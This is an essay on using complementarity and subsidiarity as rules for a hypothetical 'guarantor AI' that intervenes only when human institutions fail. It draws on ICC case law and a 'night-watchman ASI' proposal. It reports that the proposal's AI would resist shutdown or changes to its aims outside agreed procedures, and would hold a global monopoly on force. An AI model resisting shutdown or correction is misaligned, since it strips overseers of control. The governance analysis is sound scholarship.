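# Complementarity and subsidiarity as rules for an AI guarantor that acts only when human institutions fail

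## A guarantor that acts only when a human domain has failed

Complementarity and subsidiarity are legal principles for deciding when a higher authority may act in a matter that ordinarily belongs to a lower one. The International Criminal Court (ICC) works under complementarity, and the European Union under subsidiarity. With changes, the two principles might also serve as rules for a very capable AI charged with preventing atrocities while human societies otherwise govern themselves.

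Suppose such an AI exists, and a militia in a self-governing province starts killing members of a religious minority, about eighty of them in two villages on the first night. The province has four thousand police, and their chief announces that units are on the way and will control the area within two days. He may be right, but a third of the officers have not reported for duty, the militia holds the only bridge, and some police commanders grew up with its leaders. The AI could disable the militia's vehicles and weapons within the hour. But it has promised to stay out of the province's affairs unless the province fails to stop atrocities like this, so on the first morning it has to decide whether the province has failed.

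The AI in this example is a guarantor AI, a hypothetical, very capable AI with a limited mandate to prevent atrocities and catastrophically dangerous projects, such as engineering a pandemic virus. The province is a human domain, meaning a state or other self-governing society that the guarantor has promised to leave alone except under stated conditions. Before acting there, the guarantor needs a finding of failure, a formal conclusion that the domain is inactive, unwilling or unable in a particular matter. A finding about the militia would give the guarantor no authority over the province's schools or its other crimes.

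A finding of failure can rest on inaction, unwillingness or inability. A domain is inactive if it is taking no relevant steps, for whatever reason. It is unwilling if it could act but shields the wrongdoers, stalls or only pretends to act. It is unable if it is trying, or would try, but lacks the working institutions, control or time to succeed. The police chief's announcement is hard to classify. If it is a show to buy time for friends in the militia, the province is unwilling. If the chief means it but only half the units will obey, the province is unable. If the chief means it and the units do obey, there may be no failure.

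Intervention can also take two forms, assistance and substitution. In assistance, the guarantor supplies what the domain lacks, and the domain still makes the decisions. For example, the guarantor could tell the police where the militia is and fly their units over the river while the provincial government stays in charge of the operation. If the guarantor disarms the militia itself, that is substitution, because it does the domain's job in its place.

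### Where the two principles come from

Complementarity is the younger principle. States adopted the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), on 17 July 1998. Its preamble and Article 1 make the Court "complementary to national criminal jurisdictions" (International Criminal Court, 2021). The Court can try genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but under Article 17 it must turn away a case that a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. The International Law Association (ILA) describes this as a priority rule. National courts and the ICC both have jurisdiction over these crimes, and where they compete, the national courts in principle go first. The opposite rule, primacy, puts the international court first.

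Subsidiarity began as a teaching about society. In its classic statement, the Vatican's 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo anno*, Pope Pius XI called it an injustice to assign to a higher association what "lesser and subordinate organizations can do". He wrote that larger bodies exist to help the members of society and never to "destroy and absorb them". The encyclical also contains an early version of the contrast between assistance and substitution, recording a fear that the state, under a new system of officially recognised syndicates, was replacing free activity instead of only helping it. European law adopted the principle in stages. According to the European Parliament's factsheet *The principle of subsidiarity*, the Single European Act of 1986 applied such a criterion to environmental policy without using the word, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 wrote the principle into the Union's basic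 law. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, in its *Title I Common Provisions*, now lets the Union act outside its exclusive competence only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim, whether at central, regional or local level, and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

So the European test, unlike the ICC's, has a second half that compares the two levels. That comparison would do little to limit a guarantor AI. The guarantor can disarm a militia faster than any police force can, so it would win nearly every such comparison, whatever the facts of the case. Any protection for the province has to come from the first half, the judgement about what the province itself can do.

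### The night-watchman proposal

The blog post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes something close to a guarantor AI. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) A researcher who works on aligning AI, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, wrote it as a personal proposal after a week's visit to Forethought, a research organisation. Its forerunners include an August 2022 tweet, reproduced in *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, in which David Dalrymple (davidad) called for a "night watchman Singleton". A singleton is a single agency with the final say over the world.

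The post starts from a world that has more or less solved alignment but is still dangerous, because the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and war looks possible. A leading power, or a coalition, would then build one superintelligence with the narrow job of keeping world peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the two countries. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised for a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force.

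The night watchman's central duties follow that model at the scale of states:

- It stops countries from invading other countries, and it stops large-scale bioterrorism.
- It prevents rival superintelligences, either by blocking the training runs that might produce them or by auditing the results. It keeps improving itself, so that the ceiling on other AIs can rise.
- It watches the world closely enough to do these things, with as little intrusion as possible.
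- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the powers agreed on when they built it.

Beyond peacekeeping, the night watchman would also block premature claims to outer space, prevent permanent "lock-in" such as AI-enforced authoritarian rule, and stop extortion in negotiations between countries. One commenter complained that these extra duties would make the whole proposal unacceptable to every major nation.

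The author expects the night watchman to use little force. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers might insist on exceptions, and the author imagines, with regret, an explicit exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

Atrocities inside a country get much less space. Genocide is listed among the catastrophes to prevent, alongside a bioterrorist's release of a virus. Small crimes and disputes, "such as one-off murders", stay with nation-states, which can handle them in conventional ways. For cases in between, the author suggests interpreting the mandate much as courts interpret statutes. A group of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help could decide what the night watchman should do. Alternatively, the night watchman could resolve the ambiguity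 itself, if instructed to simulate a particular panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach, or to do what a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power, would require. A consensus of the major powers could amend its duties or retire it. In one variant, several systems share the work. One decides which actions would keep the peace, another verifies that they fall within the mandate, and another carries them out.

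Applied to the province, the proposal gives an answer that is probably too quick. Eighty killings in two villages are well past a one-off murder. They may already be genocide, because Article 6 of the International Criminal Court's statute covers killing members of a religious group with intent to destroy that group in whole or in part, and it sets no minimum number of dead. On that reading, the night watchman has authority from the first night, even if the police are an hour from the bridge. The line between genocide and murder sorts harms by kind and size, regardless of who else is dealing with them.

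The proposal specifies what the AI is to prevent but contains no test for when local institutions have had their chance. This hardly matters in the Polish example, because the government best placed to call off the invasion ordered it. It matters more when a militia commits a massacre, because the police are responsible for stopping the militia and might do so. An interpretive panel, real or simulated, could decide whether the police have had their chance, but it would need a standard to decide by. The province's self-government depends on that standard, although it is a fair amount to ask of a week's work and the author is open about leaving details to negotiation.

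One commenter pointed to the same gap by asking who may intervene if a state becomes brutally oppressive to its own citizens. The commenter also asked whether the night watchman would step in, or let other powers do so, if a state began a genocide against a regional ethnic group and the group tried to secede. The secession case is awkward even with the terms defined above, because someone has to decide whether the domain is the state or the region. If it is the state, the government itself is doing the killing, and the ground for a finding is unwillingness. If the region already counts as its own domain, the state's army is an outside attacker, and the region's failure to repel it looks like inability. The commenter concluded that no simple, unambiguous rules without loopholes can describe international politics. That is probably right, although courts often apply loose terms such as "unable"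 and make them somewhat more precise case by case.

Other readers questioned whether anyone could rely on the night watchman's restraint. One compared the plan to the United States acting as world policeman while trying to commit itself to respecting other nations' sovereignty, and observed that powerful actors have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when such judges were available. Another did not believe that an entity could be in charge of the world "but also really chill". A third thought a global monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism.

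### Two errors, and what the promise is worth

On that first morning the guarantor can make two kinds of error. In a wrongful finding, it decides that a domain has failed when that domain would have dealt with the matter itself. For example, the guarantor disarms the militia although the police would have done so by the following evening. In a missed failure, the guarantor makes no finding, the police never cross the river, and the killing continues.

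A wrongful finding does some of its harm later, though it looks like the lesser mistake when eighty people are already dead. The province has lost control of a matter it was handling, and its officials may hold back next time and wait for the guarantor. Other domains learn that a credible two-day plan will not keep the guarantor out. The guarantor may also never discover its mistake, because once it has disarmed the militia, nobody can observe what the police would have done. The deaths from a missed failure are visible, and people will demand to know why the guarantor waited. A guarantor that adjusts its rule in response to the errors people see will therefore tend to step in earlier and earlier, even if most of its recent findings were wrongful.

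For a given body of evidence, the two errors also trade off. A rule that requires near-certainty before any finding protects domains but leads to more missed failures, and a rule that accepts mere suspicion does the opposite. Better evidence can reduce both errors. The right threshold depends on how likely and how bad each error is, which one can estimate at least roughly in numbers. If the guarantor misses a massacre in one province, people die there, but if it misses a project that could start a pandemic, people could die everywhere, so the same threshold need not suit both halves of its mandate.

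The guarantor promises to leave a domain alone unless the domain fails, so how much the promise restrains it depends on what counts as failure. If the guarantor may find failure whenever it would do the job better than the local police, it can keep the promise to the letter and still intervene anywhere, because it would always do better. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, under subsidiarity, an agent more capable than every human institution trivially meets the condition of "demonstrated incapacity". If only the complete collapse of police and courts counts as failure, the guarantor would rarely interfere, but it also couldn't stop atrocities where those institutions still function, and governments in good working order have carried out genocides.

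A usable test has to fall between these, and the domain has to be able to apply it too. If the province can tell from facts available to both sides what would make the guarantor step in, it can organise its police accordingly and object when the guarantor gets the facts wrong. If only the guarantor can apply the test, the province cannot tell whether the guarantor has kept its promise.

### How far the law carries

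Nobody appears to have worked out how the ICC's test would apply to an AI guarantor. Rost comes closest, with an evaluation of superintelligent authority that uses subsidiarity as one of six criteria, and reports that no established literature addresses such a role directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the related open question of how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. It adds that, after a successful American national project, future superintelligent systems could take over this question. That is uncomfortable if the same systems would also do the intervening.

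The legal record is good evidence of how conditional rules work among human institutions when governments contest them. Any conclusion drawn from it about a guarantor AI is an inference, and the analogy has weaknesses.

Under its statute, the ICC tries individuals, and it does so after the event. If it finds a state unable to prosecute, a particular suspect may face judges in The Hague. To assess inability, the Court looks at the national judicial system and at whether the state can obtain the accused and the evidence. The guarantor instead has to forecast what a police force will do in the next two days, and a province with excellent courts could still have police who cannot retake a bridge. The Court's timetable is also too slow for the guarantor, because a militia can finish an attack in a week. Under Article 18, a state has a month to tell the Court that it is investigating, and if the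 Prosecutor then defers to the state, the ordinary review comes six months later.

The principle is also widely accepted without as much agreement on its foundations. Liss (2025), in *Complementarity and the Normative Structure of International Criminal Law*, argues that scholars have failed to give complementarity a coherent normative justification, and proposes a new one. The justification affects whether the principle carries over to AI. If states should go first out of respect for self-government, that reason may apply just as strongly to an AI guarantor. If they should go first because a court in The Hague has few staff and is far from the witnesses, the reason mostly doesn't apply, since a very capable AI would have neither problem.

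Consent is another difference. The ICC rests on a treaty among states, and the Union may act only within the competences its members have conferred on it. In the night-watchman proposal, the major powers negotiate the mandate, and a small province may have had no part in it.

A guarantor AI would differ most from the ICC and the EU in its power. The ICC has no police. It asks states to arrest and surrender suspects, and the people it convicts serve their sentences in the prisons of states that agree to take them. A contribution to the ICC Forum's *The Anniversary Question* describes the Court as "entirely reliant on the willing cooperation of states", down to its day-to-day funding. The EU also depends on lower levels of government. According to the European Parliament, local and regional authorities implement and use about 70% of EU legislation. If either body makes a mistaken finding, it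 therefore has to rely on people who can refuse, delay or appeal. The Rome Statute's preamble also states that nothing in the treaty authorises a state party to intervene in another state's internal affairs. A guarantor AI would apply the Statute's test with overwhelming power, which it could use within the hour and without anyone's cooperation.

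## The order of questions at the International Criminal Court: inaction, unwillingness, inability

Article 17 of the Rome Statute gives the judges a sequence of questions, and in many cases they never get past the first. A case is "admissible" if the Court may take it. It is inadmissible if a state is dealing with it or has dealt with it, and the state's unwillingness or inability matters only as an exception to that. For a case that no national court has yet tried, the order is:

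1. Is a state with jurisdiction investigating or prosecuting this case, or has it investigated and decided not to prosecute? If neither, the case is admissible.
2. If so, is the state unwilling or unable to do this genuinely? If it is, the case is admissible after all. If it isn't, the Court must leave the case to the state.

A separate rule bars the Court from trying most people whom a national court has already tried for the same conduct, and every case must also be grave enough to justify action by the Court. The common summary, that the ICC may act only when a state is unwilling or unable, leaves out the first question, which is whether any state is acting or has acted on the case. Some of the Court's judges made the same mistake, and the appeal decision that corrected it settled the order of the questions.

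### Inaction comes first

The ICC Prosecutor accused Germain Katanga of crimes in the 24 February 2003 attack on Bogoro, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congo handed him over in October 2007. The day before his transfer, a Congolese military prosecutor closed the proceedings against him so that the ICC could deal with everything together. Katanga then argued that the ICC had no right to try him, because the Congo was willing and able to do so.

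The Congolese government said it had never investigated Bogoro because it lacked the capacity. The trial judges called the Congo unwilling, but to do so they had to recognise a second kind of unwillingness that Article 17 does not mention, in which a state wants the suspect brought to justice but not in its own courts. Katanga's lawyers said the Congo was neither unwilling nor unable.

In the ICC's *Judgment on the Appeal of Mr. Germain Katanga against the Oral Decision* (2009), the Appeals Chamber held that the case was admissible because the Congo had no proceedings against Katanga, so nobody had to choose between these accounts. Asking about willingness or ability first would "put the cart before the horse". The Chamber reasoned that Article 17 refers to a state that is unable to carry out "the" investigation, which presupposes that one exists. It also relied on the treaty's purpose, since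 on Katanga's reading a state that could investigate but did not intend to would block the Court indefinitely, and nobody would try the suspect.

Katanga had also objected that states would leave their duty to prosecute to the ICC. The judges replied that the Court cannot order a state to open an investigation, and that it was speculative to think a state would open one just because the ICC had rejected the case. They added that the Court may still decline a case that a state gives up, so a state's inaction allows the Court to act but does not require it to.

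This order is attractive for the guarantor because it can postpone the hardest questions. If the province's police have done nothing about the militia, the guarantor need not work out whether their chief is cowardly, complicit or short of fuel for his trucks.

### The same case

A state may be investigating, but not the same matter as the Court. Kenya's challenge in 2011 forced the Court to decide how closely the two investigations must match. The Court had summoned six Kenyans in two cases over the violence that followed the country's disputed election. One case concerned William Ruto, a former agriculture minister, Henry Kosgey and Joshua Sang. Kenya replied that it was conducting its own investigation of the violence, working upwards from lower-level perpetrators. It argued that investigating people at the same level of the hierarchy as the ICC's suspects was enough.

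The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of Kenya against the decision* (2011) rejected Kenya's appeal, with one judge dissenting. Once the Court has named suspects, a national investigation must cover the same individual and "substantially the same conduct". The test is looser before then because the suspects are often still unknown. Kenya also invoked a presumption in favour of national courts. The majority answered that Article 17 favours them only to the extent that they are actually investigating or prosecuting, or have done so.

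The case of Simone Gbagbo, then the wife of former Ivorian president Laurent Gbagbo, shows how strict the test can be. The ICC suspected her of sharing responsibility for murder, rape and persecution during the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election. The charges concerned four events, including the shelling of a market in Abobo and a massacre in Yopougon. Ivorian authorities had arrested her in April 2011 and opened three sets of proceedings, but only one concerned crimes against individuals. The other two concerned economic crimes and crimes against the state.

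In December 2014 the pre-trial judges of the ICC (2014) set aside the Ivorian charges against Simone Gbagbo for economic crimes and crimes against the state because they concerned different conduct from the ICC case, although an Ivorian court had already sent the second group of charges to trial. The following March, an Ivorian court sentenced her to twenty years in prison for undermining state security (Coalition for the ICC, 2015). In May the Appeals Chamber nonetheless confirmed that the ICC case was admissible (ICC, 2015). A state can therefore sentence someone to two decades in prison and still count as inactive. This is defensible, though it sounds perverse, because a verdict about state security would have left the killings and rapes without a ruling from any court.

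The national case must match the ICC's case on the facts, and the legal label matters much less. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy on Complementarity and Cooperation* (2024) notes that a state need not charge anyone with an "international crime", so an ordinary murder charge can be enough. But the charges must capture what happened. For sexual crimes, the national offence must contain a sexual or gender component.

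The ICC tries people, so it compares suspects and conduct. A guarantor AI is supposed to stop harm, so it should instead check whether human institutions are dealing with the same harm. If the province's police are arresting smugglers in the capital, or even chasing another unit of the same militia two valleys away, they are doing nothing about the two villages. If they are moving the villagers to safety instead of fighting the militia, they are dealing with the same harm, and that should count as action.

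### What a state has to show

The state carries the burden of proving that it is investigating. In the Kenyan case, the ICC judges defined investigating as taking steps to find out whether this suspect is responsible for this conduct, such as interviewing witnesses or suspects, collecting documents and running forensic analyses. Being ready to take such steps is not enough, and neither is a government's assurance that it is taking them. Kenya argued that the Court should presume a state's statements to be accurate and made in good faith unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary, which the judges called untenable.

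Only two of the 29 annexes Kenya filed related specifically to the case. The first was a letter dated 14 April 2011, in which the Attorney General told the police to investigate the six suspects. Kenya had told the Court two weeks earlier that it was already investigating them. The second was a police report from May, which mentioned an open file on Ruto and described the team as "currently on the ground" without listing anything the team had done. Kenya also asserted that officers had revisited crime scenes, but it supplied no police reports showing when or where.

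Kenya reasonably complained that the rules had obliged it to bring its challenge at the earliest opportunity, before it could fully prepare the case. The judges replied that a state does not have to bring a challenge until it can point to a competing investigation. Lawyers for Ruto and Sang argued that confidential leads and sources are hard to turn into results fit to show in open court. That problem would be worse for a police force in the middle of an operation, because it can hardly publish its plans.

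Côte d'Ivoire showed far more investigative work than Kenya, but its challenge also failed. It had opened its investigation into crimes against individuals on 6 February 2012. The ICC judges found only a handful of relevant steps in the next 32 months, including a site visit, the hearing of one alleged victim and the questioning of Gbagbo. They found no investigative steps between January 2013 and February 2014, the period in which Côte d'Ivoire brought its challenge. Gbagbo gave investigators real information only in interviews in September and October 2014, after the judges had invited Côte d'Ivoire to send more evidence.

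The judges required investigative steps that were "tangible, concrete and progressive" and found Côte d'Ivoire's steps "sparse and disparate". They also could not tell which acts the Ivorian investigators were looking into, because the documents mostly repeated provisions of the criminal code. A state must be able to outline its case even at an early stage, since otherwise nobody can check whether it is the same as the Court's case. The judges rejected the challenge on these grounds, so they never examined whether Côte d'Ivoire was unwilling or unable.

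This makes the first question harder than it looks. In the Kenyan case, the ICC judges insisted that whether an investigation exists is a separate question from whether it is genuine. But deciding that a few scattered steps over 32 months do not amount to an investigation requires judging how good those steps are. A footnote in the judgment supports this by quoting the legal scholar Jo Stigen's view that an examination without a sufficient measure of thoroughness counts as inaction. Inaction is easy to observe when a state has done nothing, but when it has done a little, the judges have to decide whether that is enough, and some of what they then call inaction could equally be delay or incapacity.

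In the province, the police chief's announcement that units are on the way has about as much evidential value as Kenya's assertions. Movement orders, the names of officers who have reported for duty and the trucks' positions would be the kind of evidence the ICC asks for. The chief could produce these in an hour and show them to the guarantor in confidence, which would answer at least part of Ruto and Sang's point.

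### Sham proceedings and poor ones

If a state does pass the first test, the judges turn to whether its proceedings are genuine. Inability has its own definition in Article 17(3), which the Libyan cases tested most directly. For unwillingness, Article 17(2) names three signs:

- **Shielding:** the state is running the proceedings, or made its decision, for the purpose of protecting the person from criminal responsibility.
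- **Unjustified delay:** the delay is, in the circumstances, inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice.
- **Lack of independence or impartiality:** the proceedings are not independent or not impartial, and the state is also conducting them in a way that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice.

All three grounds for finding a state unwilling depend on intent. Delay or bias counts only if it suggests that the state does not intend to bring the suspect to justice. Since officials who run a sham trial rarely admit it, the ICC's judges have to infer intent from what the state does.

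The ICC Office of the Prosecutor says that in recent years it has had to assess whether national proceedings are genuine, as well as cases of inaction, and that judges have yet to test many of the issues. Its policy is therefore the fullest account of how to tell a sham proceeding from a merely poor one, though the policy is not binding and the Office can revise it.

Under the policy, the Office checks whether the outcome is "manifestly inconsistent" with the material the national authorities had, not whether the Prosecutor would have decided differently. It judges the authorities by their own country's law and practice rather than by how the ICC would have run the case. Because one institution may be willing while another is not, the Office also looks at the other parts of the national system that affect the proceedings. If a decision is unreasonable enough to show an intent to shield the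 suspect, the state is unwilling. The policy also treats some responses as so deficient that they amount to inaction, which again blurs the line between the two steps.

The reason for a defect also matters. Libya was prosecuting Abdullah Al-Senussi, Muammar Gaddafi's former intelligence chief, who had no lawyer. His defence at the ICC argued that the reason he had none was irrelevant. The ICC rejected this argument in its *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi against the decision* (2014). It found that he lacked a lawyer mainly because of the security situation in Libya, which did not by itself show unwillingness.

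Some of this would help with the police chief. Two days may be a suspiciously long time to reach two villages, and it is best compared with how quickly the same force reached earlier riots. How quickly the guarantor could get there isn't evidence of the chief's intentions. If the trucks usually take four hours and this time the chief's deputy, a school friend of the militia's leader, sent them by a longer route, the province starts to look unwilling, even though the governor may be entirely sincere.

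### Trials that are unfair to the accused

The failures discussed so far involve states that are too lenient toward the accused. Al-Senussi's lawyers argued that unfairness to the accused is also a form of unwillingness. They wanted their client tried in The Hague because they expected Libya to treat him unfairly.

In his 2006 article *The Shadow Side of Complementarity*, Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued that Article 17 lets the ICC take over a case for lack of due process only when the state has designed its proceedings to make the defendant harder to convict. If they are designed to make conviction easier, the Court has to defer, however unfair they are. Many scholars at the time thought that any denial of due process to the defendant was enough. Heller's reading follows from the Article's three signs of unwillingness, which all concern suspects who may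 escape justice. A state that is railroading a suspect towards a conviction is not helping him escape. As his title suggests, Heller did not think this was a good feature of the Statute.

Al-Senussi's defence argued for the other reading. Under Article 17(2), the judges must have regard to "the principles of due process recognized by international law", and under Article 21(3) they must interpret the Statute consistently with human rights. The defence said that bringing someone to justice must include treating him humanely and trying him fairly. Libya answered that the ICC was not designed to be a human rights court. The Prosecutor took a position between the two, arguing that unfairness should make a case admissible only when even the most basic fairness is completely absent and the proceedings are a travesty of justice. Counsel for the victims partly agreed with the defence, arguing that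 proceedings that breached Al-Senussi's basic rights were inconsistent with bringing him to justice.

The ICC judges conceded that at first sight the text could support the defence, but they mostly agreed with Heller. They held that proceedings inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice are, in general, sham proceedings that protect him. They left an exception for violations "so egregious" that the proceedings can no longer provide any genuine form of justice. Even if the lack of a lawyer during the investigation had violated Al-Senussi's right to a fair trial, it did not reach that threshold, partly because Libya accepted that the trial could not begin until he had one. The judges also held that a state may have prosecuted genuinely without obtaining a conviction, for example if a court acquits or stops a trial because it can no longer be fair.

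In *ICC decision to allow Abdallah al-Senussi to stand trial in Libya* (2014), Amnesty International deplored the ruling for in effect approving unfair proceedings. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch said in the Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society* that Libya had done little to give al-Senussi basic due process.

Heller and the judges seem to be right about the text. The third sign requires both that the proceedings lack independence or impartiality and that they be inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice, and the defence's reading makes the second requirement nearly redundant. The policy arguments are more evenly balanced. The rule gives a state that wants to keep its case a reason to err towards conviction. Under the alternative, the ICC would supervise criminal justice in every country with weak courts and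 take cases from states that are making a real effort. The exception for egregious violations softens the rule, but how much will be unclear until judges apply it to a case.

A guarantor AI would meet a version of this dispute whenever a domain stops an atrocity brutally. Suppose a province's police retake the villages, hold three hundred men without charge and beat some of them. If that counted as failure, the guarantor's limited mandate would become a general power to inspect policing. On the *Al-Senussi* approach, the province has not failed, because it stopped the killing. If the police start shooting the prisoners, the guarantor doesn't need a special exception, because the shootings may be a separate atrocity and would require their own finding. The guarantor can separate these questions more cleanly than the ICC can because its mandate covers harms, whereas the ICC's covers cases.

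### Should a guarantor's rule rest on inaction?

In Katanga's case, the Kenyan cases and Simone Gbagbo's, the judges let the prosecution go ahead without deciding whether the state was unwilling or unable. Most of the Court's admissible cases likewise rest on the state's inaction. There is a good practical reason to copy this, because police records show whether a force has moved, whereas judging whether it could retake a bridge by tomorrow evening requires a forecast. Under a rule based on inaction, a domain also knows that it can keep the guarantor out by starting to do something about the harm and keeping a record of what it does.

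But the ICC's version of the rule would not be safe for an AI guarantor without changes. One difficulty is that a state may lack evidence that the Prosecutor has, as Kenya argued. Its police reported that most of the names on the Prosecutor's list had taken them by surprise. The ICC judges replied that if a lack of evidence keeps a state from investigating someone, there is no competing investigation. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor notes that the Prosecutor also doesn't have to hand over the evidence first so that the state can mount a challenge.

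This may be tolerable for a court with a few investigators, but a guarantor AI would usually know about a plot before the local police did. Under the Kenyan rule, the domain would count as inactive when the guarantor discovered the plot, so the guarantor could immediately find that the domain had failed. For a guarantor, inaction should therefore normally count only after the domain knows enough to act and has had some time to do so, although how much time is harder to decide when people are already dying.

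The other difficulty is that a state may have chosen a remedy the rule doesn't recognise. Article 17 refers to investigation and prosecution but not to amnesties or truth commissions, which a state may prefer because it thinks trials would restart the war. If a parliament passes a blanket amnesty and nobody investigates, the state is inactive in the Court's sense, however carefully the parliament weighed the decision.

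The argument for inadmissibility is stronger when a truth commission examines individual cases. Under Article 17(1)(b), a case is inadmissible if the state has investigated it and decided not to prosecute, and the ICC judges in Katanga's case said that this provision is meant to make the Court respect genuine decisions of that kind. They found that the Congo had made no such decision, because it wanted Katanga prosecuted elsewhere. A commission that hears a perpetrator's confession and then grants him amnesty has decided that no court should try him, which fits the provision much better.

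Even so, the state would have to show that the commission's work was an investigation. It would also have to address the first sign of unwillingness, because removing criminal responsibility through an amnesty looks a lot like shielding someone from it. The state could plausibly argue that its purpose was peace and that shielding was only the means, but this stretches the wording.

A guarantor has less reason to be this narrow, because its task is to prevent harm, not to punish. Suppose the provincial governor sends a priest and two elders to offer the militia an amnesty if it leaves the villages by nightfall. The governor is plainly acting if any relevant step counts. Under a rule that counts only police operations, however, the offer would be inaction, and the guarantor might disarm the militia just as its commanders were agreeing to leave.

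The wider rule also makes pretense easier, because a governor who wants the killing to continue can still send a priest. The more kinds of remedy the guarantor accepts, the more often it has to judge whether one is genuine, a question the inaction test had let it postpone. The judges' demand for a clear outline in the Gbagbo case suggests a partial answer. The domain could choose its own remedy, but it would have to say which harm the remedy is meant to stop, what steps it will take, and by when. If the deadline is nightfall and the militia is still in the villages then, both sides can see that the remedy has not worked.

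## What judges counted as inability in Libya and the Central African Republic

Under Article 17(3) of the Rome Statute, a state is unable only if a "total or substantial collapse or unavailability" of its national judicial system prevents it from obtaining the accused or "the necessary evidence and testimony", or from otherwise carrying out its proceedings. If a suspect flees abroad from a country with working courts, that country cannot obtain the accused, but the condition of its courts isn't the reason, so on this wording it is not unable. Collapsed courts don't settle the matter either if the government already holds the suspect and the witnesses have given their evidence. The judges decide inability "in a particular case", so they don't have to rule on whether a whole country has failed.

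In 2013 the ICC's judges applied this definition to two Libyan suspects and reached opposite results.

### Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi, May 2013

Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi was a son of Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan ruler whom rebels overthrew in 2011. The ICC wanted Saif Al-Islam on charges of murder and persecution during the government's attempt to crush the uprising. After his capture on 19 November 2011, a militia from the town of Zintan held him. In May 2012, the new government asked the ICC to leave the case to Libya.

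In the ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013), the judges asked whether Libya's authorities could investigate and try him under Libya's own code of criminal procedure, rather than as the ICC would. This made the question much easier to answer, because the code sets out what a trial requires and the judges could check each requirement against the facts.

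The government in Tripoli did not have custody of the accused. It told the judges that it was still trying to move him, and that it would train members of the Zintan brigade to join the judicial police who would guard him in Tripoli. It expected the transfer before the earliest possible trial date, in May 2013. The judges did not doubt that the government was trying, but by the time of their decision, eighteen months after his capture, Libya had shown no concrete progress and no evidence that this would soon change. Under Libyan law, a court could not try him in his absence while he was in the country and the authorities knew where he was, so there could be no trial without the transfer.

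Libya had also planned to take statements from two witnesses, but later admitted that its prosecutors could not interview them because both were in prisons the government did not yet control. The ICC Prosecutor had suggested that weak control over some prisons had no direct bearing on the Gaddafi investigation. The judges disagreed and pointed to the two missing interviews.

Libya answered that its trial judges had discretion to order protective measures for witnesses. It offered no evidence of any specific protection programme, and it was unclear whether defence witnesses would benefit from one. The ICC judges found that Libya had not shown it could protect witnesses, though they did not find it incapable of doing so.

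Gaddafi also had no lawyer in Libya. Ministry of Justice officials had approached the Libyan Law Society and another lawyers' body without success, and were turning to the bar associations of Tunisia and Egypt. His defence team at the ICC warned that lawyers who acted for associates of the old regime were at risk. A trial without a lawyer would breach Libya's own legal protections, and Libya had not shown how it would find him one.

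These problems fell short of a collapse of Libya's justice system. The judges accepted that the institutions of justice "may exist and function" there, and they acknowledged Libya's efforts to rebuild them with foreign help. They still found the system "unavailable" for this case, because the authorities could not yet apply it in full in the areas that mattered. The result would have been the same even if courts in Tripoli had been hearing ordinary criminal cases every day. According to Gaddafi's defence, a court was also operating in Zintan, where a separate trial of him had opened in January 2013 on charges that included insulting the national flag.

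That reading of "unavailable" would suit a guarantor AI. The province's four thousand police may be able to direct traffic and solve burglaries but unable to cross one river by tomorrow night. A guarantor that followed the ICC would need to take over only the matter of the two villages, and would not have to call the whole police force a failure.

The 2013 finding of inability has limited authority because the judges did not strictly need to make it. They had also held that Libya had not shown it was investigating the same case as the ICC, which was enough to reject its challenge. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Libya* (2014), a majority of the appeal judges upheld that ground. Inability becomes relevant only once a state has shown that it is acting on the same case, so they declined to consider Libya's arguments about it and neither endorsed nor overturned the finding.

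### Abdullah Al-Senussi, October 2013

In the ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2013), issued a little over four months after the Gaddafi decision, the same three judges found Libya able to try Al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief.

Libya was still unsafe. The government still did not control every prison, and it had told the judges nothing new about witness protection. According to material the defence cited, two witnesses had told the ICC Prosecutor's office that they would no longer testify against either man because they feared for their security. The defence also said that militias had abducted and abused the deputy prosecutor in the Libyan case. Libya disputed this, and the judges could not tell whether the incident was related to his work on the case.

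The result differed mainly because of what Libya had already done. The government held Al-Senussi in a prison in Tripoli, so it could obtain the accused. Its investigators had collected statements from witnesses and victims, written orders, medical records and flight documents. The judges said that the "necessary" evidence need not include all possible evidence, and they saw no sign that the collection would stop. On 19 September 2013 the case against Al-Senussi and 37 other former officials moved to the accusation stage, which in Libya comes between investigation and trial. The hearing that day passed without incident, despite protests outside.

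Al-Senussi had no lawyer either, and on this point the two decisions are hard to reconcile. The judges warned that this could become a "fatal obstacle", since Libyan law did not allow a trial without a lawyer. In May, they had not been satisfied when Libya described how it had approached bar associations. In October, they accepted its statement that many local lawyers from Al-Senussi's own tribe were willing to represent him and lacked only a formal power of attorney. Willing lawyers are better evidence that a defendant will be represented than an approach to a bar association abroad. But the assurance came from the state that wanted to keep the case, and the judges said only that they had no reason to question it.

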